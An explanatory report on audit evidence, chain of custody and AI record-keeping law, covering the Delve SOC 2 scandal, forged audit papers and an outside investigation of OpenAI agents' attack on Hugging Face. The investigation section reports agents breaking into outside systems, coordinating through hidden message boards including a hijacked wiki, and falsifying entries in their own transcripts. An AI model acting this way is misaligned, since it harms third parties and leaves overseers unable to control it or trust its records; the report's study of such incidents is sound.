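Delve published its denial on 20 March, and clients including Lovable, an AI start-up, announced they were moving to rivals, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. By 9 April, the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its programme, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026).

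In his statement, Kaushik apologised to customers for the inconvenience and said that Delve had grown too quickly to meet its own standards. He offered them free repeat audits, dropped some audit firms and halted all automation that touched auditors' work. He also said that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it in a smear campaign. Even if this is true, stolen records can still be authentic, and Kaushik described the leaked spreadsheet as Delve's.

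The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the standards for SOC 2 work, is looking into the allegations but has not named the vendor. The AICPA says it will act against members who broke its standards and help state authorities deal with unlicensed firms. It oversees accountants, so it cannot discipline a software company. As of the end of November 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations.

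The AICPA has also changed the guidance for peer reviews, in which accountants from one firm inspect another firm's work. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. Where the risk seems high, reviewers may compare about five files, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Accountants knew about this warning sign before the scandal. In February, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* cited one who said that any five reports from some providers were the same apart from the client's logo.

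Pearlman points out in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* that a new audit firm's first peer review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. A firm that is "enrolled in peer review" may therefore not have been reviewed yet, so a buyer should ask for the result of its last review.

A low price can also be a warning. DeepDelver says Delve cut its offer from $15,000 to $6,000 while adding a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole fee had gone to the penetration testers, they would have earned only $30 an hour.

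### BF Borgers copied last year's papers

An audit firm can also fabricate its own records without AI. In May 2024, the SEC charged BF Borgers, a Colorado firm, with deliberate and systemic failures in audits and reviews used in more than 1,500 company filings. According to the SEC, staff copied working papers from a client's previous audit, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The papers described planning meetings and reviews by senior staff that never took place. BF Borgers agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, and both accepted a permanent ban on practising before the SEC.

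The PCAOB inspected 30 of the firm's audits and found deficiencies in 29, but the firm faced minimal consequences for years, according to Oliver in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*.

Comparing each file with the previous year's would have exposed the copying with little effort. The AICPA's new guidance includes such a comparison for SOC 2 reports. A firm that asked a language model to rewrite last year's papers would be much harder to catch this way, and the inspector would have to ask the client whether the planning meeting took place.

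### Documents that nobody checked

A company can also submit false documents without meaning to deceive anyone, if it lets AI write them and nobody reads them carefully. In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which had used AI agents to write specifications, procedures and production records for drug products. Purolea had never carried out process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. Purolea said the AI agent had not identified the requirement, according to Saram Consulting's *How Auditors Are Tackling AI in Life Sciences* (2026).

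The FDA replied that a company using AI to write documents must check that they are accurate and comply with the rules, and that an authorised person in its quality unit must approve them. On this account, Purolea relied on documents that omitted a validation, rather than forging evidence of one. An auditor who checked only whether the documents agreed with each other would have missed the problem.

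Two months later, the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, described AI-written replies from companies it had inspected. Some cited regulations and guidance that do not exist. Saram Consulting reports that one reply, about a patient safety risk, was 90 pages long, and that such replies could raise an inspector's reading time from about 4 hours to more than 20.

An inspector can easily expose an invented regulation by looking it up. The time needed to review replies is a bigger problem. An inspector with 1,600 hours a year could read 400 replies at 4 hours each, but only 80 at 20 hours each. A company could exploit this by deliberately sending an auditor too many plausible documents, and even a careless company wastes some of the auditor's time. Regulators could limit the length of replies, and could stop reading and return any reply that cites a nonexistent rule.

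Whether a record was forged or produced carelessly matters for punishment, since crimes such as making a false entry under section 1519 require intent. It matters less for the audit, because an auditor cannot rely on a made-up safety test, whether it came from a manager or an unsupervised model.

### Tests on the documents themselves

Software can measure how much text two reports share by splitting each into overlapping runs of, say, five words. If each report has 1,000 distinct runs and 900 appear in both, the two reports contain 1,100 distinct runs in total and share 82% of them. Standard wording about controls will raise this figure for honest reports too, so the comparison is more useful if the auditor first removes that wording and compares only what should differ, such as dates, samples and test results.

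For numbers, auditors sometimes use Benford's law. In many large sets of amounts that range from a few dollars to hundreds of thousands, the share of amounts with first digit d is close to

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

This gives 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. People who invent amounts may use the digits more evenly.

The test raises many false alarms. Among 1,000 invoices, about 301 should begin with 1, with a standard error of 14.5. If 60 are genuine monthly invoices for $150 and the rest follow the law, the expected count rises to about 343. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 200 tries. The law also doesn't apply to figures in a narrow range. Genuine strength readings for the aluminium described earlier, such as 312 and 318, would nearly all begin with 3.

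Checking digits against Benford's law misses forgeries. Diekmann found in 2007 that when students invented statistical results, the first digits came close to Benford's law, although later digits fitted less well. A forger who knows about the test can use a line of code to generate amounts that follow the law. An unusual pattern of digits is a reason to examine particular invoices, but a normal pattern is almost no evidence that they are genuine.

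File metadata, the details that software stores about a file, can expose a careless forger. Minutes of a March meeting might have a creation date in August, for example. But the later date may be innocent, as when someone converts an old document to a PDF, and a forger can change the date with free tools. Logs kept by the system that produced the documents are harder to alter. Timestamps in Delve's leaked spreadsheet show that someone generated two drafts for the same client about seven hours apart, each with a different audit firm's name on the cover.

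Content credentials are a more secure kind of metadata. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or editing program attaches the file's hash and a signed statement of how it made or changed the file. Some AI image generators also attach these statements, so an auditor may find one showing that a supposed photograph came from AI. A forger can remove the statement by taking a screenshot, and most genuine documents have no credentials, so their absence means very little.

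Auditors could instead require credentials on new evidence, such as photographs of a server room. The signature would then show which device signed the picture, provided the device is secure. In September 2025, Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates after a photographer got one to sign an image it had not captured. Even a secure camera will sign a photograph of a false document.

### Asking for the data behind the document

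A better defence is to ask for fewer documents. To check that employees' laptops are encrypted, an auditor can query the system that manages them instead of accepting screenshots. Journal of Accountancy reports that audit software can collect such data directly from clients' systems. DeepDelver says that most of the connections between Delve's software and other systems were only places to upload screenshots, but Delve says that it supports more than 120 automated connections.

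The auditor should run the query, because an employee can edit an exported spreadsheet as easily as any other document. The query covers only what is in the system, so if the management system lists 80 laptops and the payroll lists 100 employees, the auditor needs to ask about the other 20 employees. For the supposed meeting on 4 March, the calendar system may show that someone created the entry in August. The company's administrators might be able to change that date, so a log from an outside calendar or video provider is better evidence.

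People who rely on a SOC 2 report can make similar checks on a small scale. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, recommends picking 5 to 10 controls at random and looking for the evidence behind each. If half the controls were missing, five checks would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one missing control. If only a tenth were missing, ten checks would have a 65% chance. The auditor should choose the controls during the visit and watch staff open the live system, so that staff have little time to generate a document.

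## Chain of custody from the company to the auditor

An auditor who watches staff open the live system knows what the data were at that moment. By the time the data reach a report, perhaps months later, several people may have copied, converted and stored them. A chain of custody is a record of who held a piece of evidence and what they did with it. It lets the auditor show that the data in the report match the data from the visit, or find out where they changed.

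### From the log server to the report

Forensic investigators have settled on a fairly standard routine. ISO/IEC 27037, an international guideline from 2012, divides the early work into identifying, collecting, acquiring and preserving evidence. Collecting means taking the device away, and acquiring means copying the data from it. An AI auditor cannot take away a data centre, so the auditor nearly always copies:

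1. Identify the system that holds the original records, and the period and records needed.
2. Copy them without changing the original, for example through an account that can only read.
3. Hash the copy at once and write the hash down where the company cannot change it.
4. Log each transfer, with the names of the giver and the receiver, the time and the reason.
5. Lock the first copy away and work on further copies.
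6. Hash the working copy again at each handover and before publication.

In its 2006 guide to forensic techniques, the US standards agency NIST recommends hashing both the original and the copy and comparing the hashes. This is difficult on a running system because a live log keeps growing, so the practical answer is to export a fixed period to a file and hash the file. Under ISO/IEC 27037, handlers should also record any change they could not avoid making, the reason for it, and the name of the person responsible.

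### A log export that stops matching

Suppose an auditor visits the company on 5 March to collect the log for 3 March. The export lists the time of each run and its number of harmful answers: 037 at 10:05, 137 at 12:10, 041 at 14:20 and 052 at 16:30. The toy hash function from earlier, applied to all the digits in order, gives a hash of 547 for the file.

| Time | Custody entry | Hash |
|---|---|---|
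| 5 March, 09:10 | Company engineer exports the log while the auditor watches | 547 |
| 5 March, 09:25 | Engineer hands the file to the auditor on an encrypted drive | 547 |
| 5 March, 16:40 | Auditor locks the drive in the evidence store | 547 |
| 6 March, 10:00 | Evidence store gives an analyst a working copy | 547 |
| 12 March, 15:00 | Analyst passes the working copy to the report's writer | 907 |

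The file changed while the analyst had it. The locked copy still hashes to 547, so the auditor compares the two files line by line. The analyst had opened the working copy in a spreadsheet program, which shortened 037, 041 and 052 to 37, 41 and 52. None of the results changed. The auditor notes the cause in the custody record and gives the writer a fresh copy.

If the last hash had been 066, the comparison would have shown 037 in place of 137 at 12:10, and the analyst would have had to explain the change. The auditor needs the locked copy too, because the hash alone cannot show whether someone dropped a zero or falsified a result.

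Custody records protect a file only from the first hash on. Suppose the engineer had exported the log alone at 09:10 and emailed it to the auditor at 16:40. Someone at the company could have changed 137 to 037 in those seven and a half hours, and every custody entry would then have shown 066, with no mismatch. AI auditors are often in this position, because the company prepares the data before handing them over. If the company had lodged a checkpoint with an outside witness on the evening of 3 March, the auditor could have checked the export against it.

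### Electronic records in American courts

Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that offers a record must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what the party claims it is. This standard is easy to meet. Courts usually treat a gap in the chain of custody as a reason to give evidence less weight, and only rarely as a reason to exclude it.

Parties used to need a witness to vouch for many electronic records. Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* explains that, since 1 December 2017, a qualified person has been able to vouch for them in a written certificate instead. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, such as the entry and exit records of a security system. Rule 902(14) covers copies of data from a device or file, such as a phone or a hard drive. The party offering the records must notify the other side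 so that it can challenge the certificate.

Law Journal Newsletters (2018) gives the example of a company that wants to use a Windows registry report to show what someone did on a computer. An expert can explain in a certificate how the operating system creates the registry automatically, and does not have to testify. For copies, the certificate usually relies on hashes. Under the official note to Rule 902(14), quoted by Above the Law, a copy with a different hash is not identical to the original. The analyst's spreadsheet file would fail that test even though its numbers are right.

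In the example, the company's engineer could certify under Rule 902(13) that the testing software counts harmful answers accurately, and the auditor could certify under Rule 902(14) that the locked copy matches the export. A court could then admit the log and still hear evidence that it is false or that a run is missing. No rule requires a private AI auditor to collect evidence to this standard, but an auditor who expects a dispute should do so from the start, because nobody can honestly write custody entries months later.

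### How accountants test a company's own data

A chain of custody can be perfect even if the original export was incomplete. Suppose the auditor asks for every run on 3 March, and the engineer's query selects runs with the status "finished". Someone had stopped the midday run just before the end, so its status is "stopped". The export omits that run and contains only the other three, with 130 harmful answers in total, but its hash will still match at every handover.

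PCAOB's *AS 1105* requires financial auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information that the company produces, or to test the company's controls over them. To test accuracy, an auditor might pick the 14:20 entry and recount the harmful answers from the stored text. To test completeness, the auditor could read the query, or ask the database for its totals with no filter. The totals would be four runs and 267 harmful answers, so one run and 137 harmful answers are missing from the export.

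Testing the controls means checking, for example, who can edit the database or change the query. This saves work when the auditor will use the same query every month. It is a poor choice when the auditor suspects management, because management can override the controls.

The auditor must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough. A monthly total of harmful answers might be accurate and complete but useless for finding out what happened at midday on 3 March.

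A newer paragraph covers electronic records that the company receives from outside and passes to the auditor, such as a cloud provider's bill. According to PCAOB (2025), it applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company received, kept and processed it. The auditor must then test either whether the company modified the information or the controls that should have prevented modification.

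Accountants do not always sufficiently test company data or the controls over them. This failure accounted for 17% of the deficiencies found in the US regulator's inspections for 2021 and 2022.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the most detailed public example of an AI company giving outsiders its records of an incident. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They published their findings on 26 August 2026. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of access to its models for the analysis.

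OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July 2026, although almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. It said a model had first gained administrator access to the system behind the message board on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. The investigators' transcripts supported the end date, but checking the start date was outside their scope. The scope also excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

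| Visit | Transcripts | Message board |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000 reconstructed entries, then 1.2 million from the full copy |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The same 1.2 million |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 more, some overlapping with the first set | The same 1.2 million |

Besides the roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators ended up with over 70,000 messages and files. The number of entries was far higher because agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces.

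The first set of transcripts was a poor sample. The investigators took 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI searched again and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages and found the agents for roughly 30% of them. METR had already proposed a broader collection on 3 August, but OpenAI had preferred to keep the existing data and have the report describe the gap, saying a fuller collection would take much longer. After the larger test, OpenAI invited the investigators back to study a fuller set.

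OpenAI chose that set by searching the hacking exercises from 7 to 13 July for the message board's address, which produced 1,074 transcripts from the main model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider can understand this rule and predict what it would miss, such as an agent that used only some other channel. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more, but could not trace one. This is good evidence that the set was missing few of the agents that posted on the board, but it doesn't cover agents that never posted there.

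### What OpenAI attested and what it could remove

The message test partly supports OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted. If someone had cut a passage in which an agent posted a message, the message would still have been on the board with no matching action in the transcript. But someone could have deleted some of an agent's reasoning without leaving such a gap, so the investigators had little evidence beyond the attestation that the reasoning was complete. The attestation also gave no assurance about the entries that agents had falsified in about 7% of the transcripts.

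OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI had contained more than a hundred verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed thirty in the published version, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained the main model and of the restarts that had wiped parts of some transcripts. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

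OpenAI's comments also led to changes in emphasis and tone. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgements in drafting and negotiating redactions, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. Given this disclosure, readers can reasonably trust the counts more than the wording.

### Times reconstructed from the agents' own clocks

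The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times within the available time and computing budget, so the investigators estimated them. They found moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and spaced the steps between those moments evenly.

Suppose an agent saw the clock at 14:00 and again 20 steps later, at 14:10. The method allows 30 seconds per step, so the fifth step gets the time 14:02:30. If the first step was a download that took eight minutes, this estimate is about six minutes too early.

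The investigators tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding one known time and estimating it from the others. Half the errors were under about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were under five minutes, but the largest was about nine hours. The test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because clock readings tend to cluster, so most of the hidden times had others close by. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. METR expects some estimates to be wrong by hours, mostly near the start or end of a transcript or where clock readings were scarce.

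Such estimates are good enough to chart the attack hour by hour, but they would not settle whether one agent acted three minutes before another, or whether an agent acted before or after a monitoring alert.

### The dispute over independence

METR called the exercise an "excellent precedent" for independent investigation of such incidents. It stressed that OpenAI had brought in outsiders during its own inquiry, answered their questions and given them more data when they asked. Platformer pointed out that nobody had required OpenAI to publish so much detail.

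Critics objected to the terms. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford said they made a genuinely independent investigation impossible, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). He compared the investigation to a plane-crash inquiry in which someone had already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators had days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said that groups such as METR need to stay on good terms with OpenAI to keep their access. Representative Greg Casar told OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned" about the limited scope. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, two other experts, Arnold and Llerena, said that government investigators can compel evidence after a plane crash, but no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to do this for AI.

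The terms had excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, and the objection to that scope soon looked stronger. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a little-used German programming wiki as a message board. Outside researchers, working from the wiki itself, counted more than 15,000 edits by agents over about two months. Nolan reports that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after the Reuters story. OpenAI said that the episode resembled incidents it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for reporting them. However, the investigators' report had mentioned that OpenAI staff knew of improvised message boards going back to May.

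Wildeford's comparison goes too far on one point. OpenAI says it encrypted the deactivated main model, so that piece of evidence should still exist. The investigators also used their own test to find the gap in the first set of transcripts, which suggests that OpenAI did not fully control the findings. Their account of what the agents did is therefore fairly reliable, but they were much less able to detect changes that OpenAI itself might have made to the records.

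### The missing custody steps

METR's account mentions no hashes of the datasets and no log of who handled them. Several steps from the forensic routine would have answered questions that the report leaves open:

| Missing step | What the investigators had instead | What the step would have settled |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the transcripts on discovering the attack | OpenAI's attestation | Whether anyone edited them before handing them over |
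| Let an outsider run or watch the search | OpenAI's description of the search | Whether OpenAI supplied every transcript that matched |
| Supply a list of every agent launched | A sample of messages from the board | How many agents had no transcript in the set |
| Export the recorded time of each action | Estimates from clock readings | The order of actions a few minutes apart |
| Leave a sealed copy with a third party | Access to the data during the visits | Whether another team would reach the same findings |

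Hashing would have taken the least effort of these measures. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), 26 days before the last set of transcripts reached the investigators. Hashes lodged with an outsider that day would have exposed any edit made during those 26 days, but not earlier edits. To make earlier edits detectable, OpenAI would have needed to lodge checkpoints elsewhere while the agents were still working.

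The hashes would also help in court. An OpenAI engineer could easily certify under Rule 902(14) that a copy of the transcripts matched the original. It would be harder to certify under Rule 902(13) that the logging system "produces an accurate result", because agents had falsified entries. On 4 August, state attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents and data. OpenAI could comply fully and still be unable to show an outsider that a transcript had not changed between July and August.

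OpenAI says it also engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Such firms routinely keep custody records, but the METR and Redwood investigators worked from data OpenAI gave them directly.

A sealed copy of the transcripts would have been the most useful step for anyone who doubts the findings, because another team could have repeated GPT-5.6 Sol's reading with a different company's model. It would also have helped the investigators. After leaving OpenAI's offices, they added an anecdote about an agent that agreed to sacrifice its own task for the group, but they could no longer check whether the agent had followed through.

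## What AI laws and audit standards require of records

No AI law required OpenAI to hash the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack or to leave a sealed copy with an outsider. The main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York require companies to create certain records and keep some of them, and they punish some false statements. None expressly requires companies to protect records from alteration by their own staff, which Rule 17a-4 requires of US brokers.

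| Instrument | Records that must exist | How long companies must keep them | Protection from change | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Logs of use, technical documentation | Logs at least 6 months, documentation 10 years | No express rule | Fines for misleading authorities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, including test results | 10 years, through the EU representative of a foreign company | No express rule | Fines for misleading the European Commission |
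| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, release reports, incident reports | Unredacted versions, 5 years | No express rule | Ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Unredacted versions, at least 5 years | No express rule | Penalties for false statements |
| White House accord | None specified | None specified | None specified | None specified |

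### Logs and documents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The current articles are in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life. Systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, must log at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 lists only general purposes for the logs, such as identifying risks. Zhao points out that the article does not specify which records would prove a given claim.

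Suppliers and users of a high-risk system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Fraud can go undetected for much longer than that. Volkswagen, for example, sold cars with its defeat device for about five years before the road tests gave reason for suspicion.

Suppliers must keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. An annex requires this documentation to include test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. If the log of 3 March concerned a high-risk system, the supplier would have to keep it for the same ten years.

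The Act's cybersecurity article covers outsiders who tamper with a system, but not staff who edit its records. After a serious incident, a supplier must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule helps preserve the system as evidence, but it does not mention logs. The Act also exempts testing before a system reaches the market, so the logging rules would not cover an attack by a model still in development.

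In July 2026, the European Union postponed the high-risk rules through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to products, a year later. Systems put on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring tool that a company launches for private employers in November 2027 and barely changes might therefore never have to keep a log.

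Separate rules already apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers must document how they trained and tested these models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also document serious incidents.

### Fines and inspections in the EU

A company that gives a national authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same fine applies to misleading a notified body, an approved organisation that certifies some high-risk systems. If the developer of a general-purpose model misleads the Commission, the maximum is €15 million or 3%.

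A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €400 million for misleading a national authority and up to €1.2 billion for misleading the Commission about its model. Start-ups face the lower of the two limits when they mislead a national authority, so one with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €200,000. The Act has no equivalent fine for deceiving a private evaluator such as METR.

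The July regulation also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, stronger powers over records. These powers apply mainly when one company develops both a general-purpose model and the product built on it, as with most leading chatbots. The office can order the company to retain all data the office considers necessary. It can also copy records, seal them during an inspection and appoint outside auditors. A company may ignore a simple request for information but must comply with a formal decision, and it must not mislead the office in replying to either.

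A retention order resembles an American litigation hold, and a company that ignores one can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. But the order protects only records that still exist when the company receives it. Inspectors can enter only premises in the EU, and most leading developers are American or Chinese.

### False statements in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines roughly as the danger of one incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage.

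SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, except reasonable statements made in good faith. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own framework. The ban does not depend on who receives the statement, so its wording could cover a lie to a private evaluator. If the midday test had measured help with biological weapons, telling METR that the result was 037 might be illegal, but reporting a false result from a test for insults would not be.

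The California attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, closely follows California's law. The state attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 set penalties ten times as high. It also required developers to record tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, which would help an auditor more than a published framework does.

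### Protection for whistleblowers

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company left out of its records, as one did at Daihatsu. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

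A data-centre engineer who noticed the unlogged midday run might fall outside this definition. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer if they reported a suspected legal violation. New York also relies on its general law, because the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

Protection in the EU is broader. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive, which covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. An employer that dismisses someone who made a report has to prove that it had another reason. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025, but Congress appears not to have passed it.

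### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The accord had no deadlines until December, when the White House published these, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

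| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance | End of January 2027 |

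None of these commitments mentions records, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if it handed over only a few slides. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation, so it may become stricter.

### Standards still in draft

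Technical standards could fill in details that the laws leave out, such as which events to log and how to protect the log. The relevant ones appear to be unfinished:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging by AI systems | Draft international standard |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Draft European standard |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Documentation of datasets and models | Initial public draft |
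| NIST AI 200-2 | Evaluation of AI | Initial public draft |
| AIMS, from the IETF | Identity and permissions of AI agents | Working-group draft |

The European draft, prEN 18229-1, matters most for the AI Act. If the Commission accepts the finished standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers, such as those in Article 12.

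In September 2026, Zhao compared the NIST and IETF drafts with common claims about agents. NIST AI 300-1 covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. A company could follow it without mentioning the extra filter in the 14:20 test, because the filter is outside the model. NIST AI 200-2 warns that benchmarks often measure a substitute for the quality they are meant to assess, so even an accurate test record may not support the company's claim.

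Zhao cites a requirement for tamper-evident audit records in only one of these three drafts, AIMS. But AIMS is a work in progress and creates no legal duty. Under it, a log must contain the action an agent requested, but not details such as an email's recipient. An auditor could confirm that nobody had altered the entry "send email" and still not know whether the agent had sent a customer's file to a journalist. The security organisation OWASP asks developers to log such details in its guidance on agents.

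AIMS is stricter about approvals. A click in the agent's chat window counts as authorisation only if the authorisation server has issued a matching permission. This would prevent a company from presenting the agent's own note as proof that a person had approved an action.

### Four levels of assurance

None of these laws specifies how hard an auditor must look for deception. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 are an attempt to do so. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly judge one system. Higher up, they take less on trust and examine the whole company. Applied to the log of 3 March, the levels might work as follows:

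| Level | Evidence | Deception it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests of a system, with limited access and information from the company | The false "Release version" label, or the missing midday run |
| AAL-2 | More non-public records and less reliance on the company's statements | A missing run that managers and engineers have agreed to hide |
| AAL-3 | Evidence from all relevant systems and processes, with few assumptions | A run hidden with the help of an outside record-keeper |
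| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception | Only deception too small to affect the conclusions |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, as a baseline for all developers of advanced AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In their view, AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so they call for research and early trials.

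Nobody can know what the upper levels would cost until someone has tried them. As a rough guide, the Hugging Face investigation needed three researchers, six days at the company and about $400,000 worth of model access to examine a single incident closely. An audit of a whole company would need many more people. Even at €40 million a year, it would cost the company with a €40 billion turnover only 0.1% of its turnover, but it would ruin the start-up with €20 million.

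### Has any audit gone further?

METR's two investigations in 2026 went beyond AAL-1 in some respects, because the investigators saw non-public records and, in the Hugging Face case, interviewed staff. These methods resemble AAL-2, but the companies still controlled the investigators' access. No public audit appears to have reached AAL-3.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have about as much access as its own risk teams and could publish their findings, according to Krywko. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary details, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

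Maurice Chiodo objected that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with staff would find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, expected redactions to depend on politics and business rather than technical needs. Friendship is a real danger, but an outsider who stays for months is much more likely to hear about an unlogged test than one who visits for six days. Rotating the evaluators and having another outside body review redactions would reduce both problems.

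### Stronger audits or stronger penalties

The argument for deception-proof audits is that weaker audits fail when they are most needed. Kobe Steel's aluminium and copper business held a quality certificate during decades of falsification, and EY accepted a trustee's word about Wirecard's cash. Brundage and colleagues also argue that publishing more information cannot replace audits, because companies have good reasons to keep many safety details secret and outsiders need experts to interpret them. If a model could help someone kill thousands of people, finding a false test result before an attack is much better than imposing a fine afterward.

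Critics can reply that such audits do not yet exist and that attempting them would have drawbacks. Each person with access to a model's weights or security plans is another possible leak. An audit that takes six months may describe a product that customers no longer use. Qualified people are also scarce, and Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team. On this view, regulators should accept less demanding audits and rely on heavy penalties and whistleblower protections to discourage lying.

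Whether that works depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of exposure. Suppose hiding the midday result lets the company release a model a month early and earn an extra $50 million, and the chance of exposure is 10%. A fine would have to exceed $500 million to make the lie unprofitable on average. A $1 million penalty under SB 53 is far too small. The EU's maximum of €1.2 billion for the larger company would be enough if the Commission imposed it.

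Whistleblowers can raise the chance of exposure. If five people know about the hidden run and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. A fine of about $122 million would then be enough. But colleagues do not decide independently. At Kobe Steel, many people knew about the falsification, and it still lasted for decades.

Penalties and whistleblowers are therefore a weak substitute for audits, but they are a useful addition to the AAL-2 audits that companies could undergo now. Regulators could reserve AAL-3 trials for the few developers whose models pose the greatest danger, since the cost there is small compared with the possible harm.

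Without waiting for those trials, lawmakers could require large developers to send daily checkpoints of their test logs to an outside witness. Investigators could then check a whistleblower's claim that someone had altered a result.
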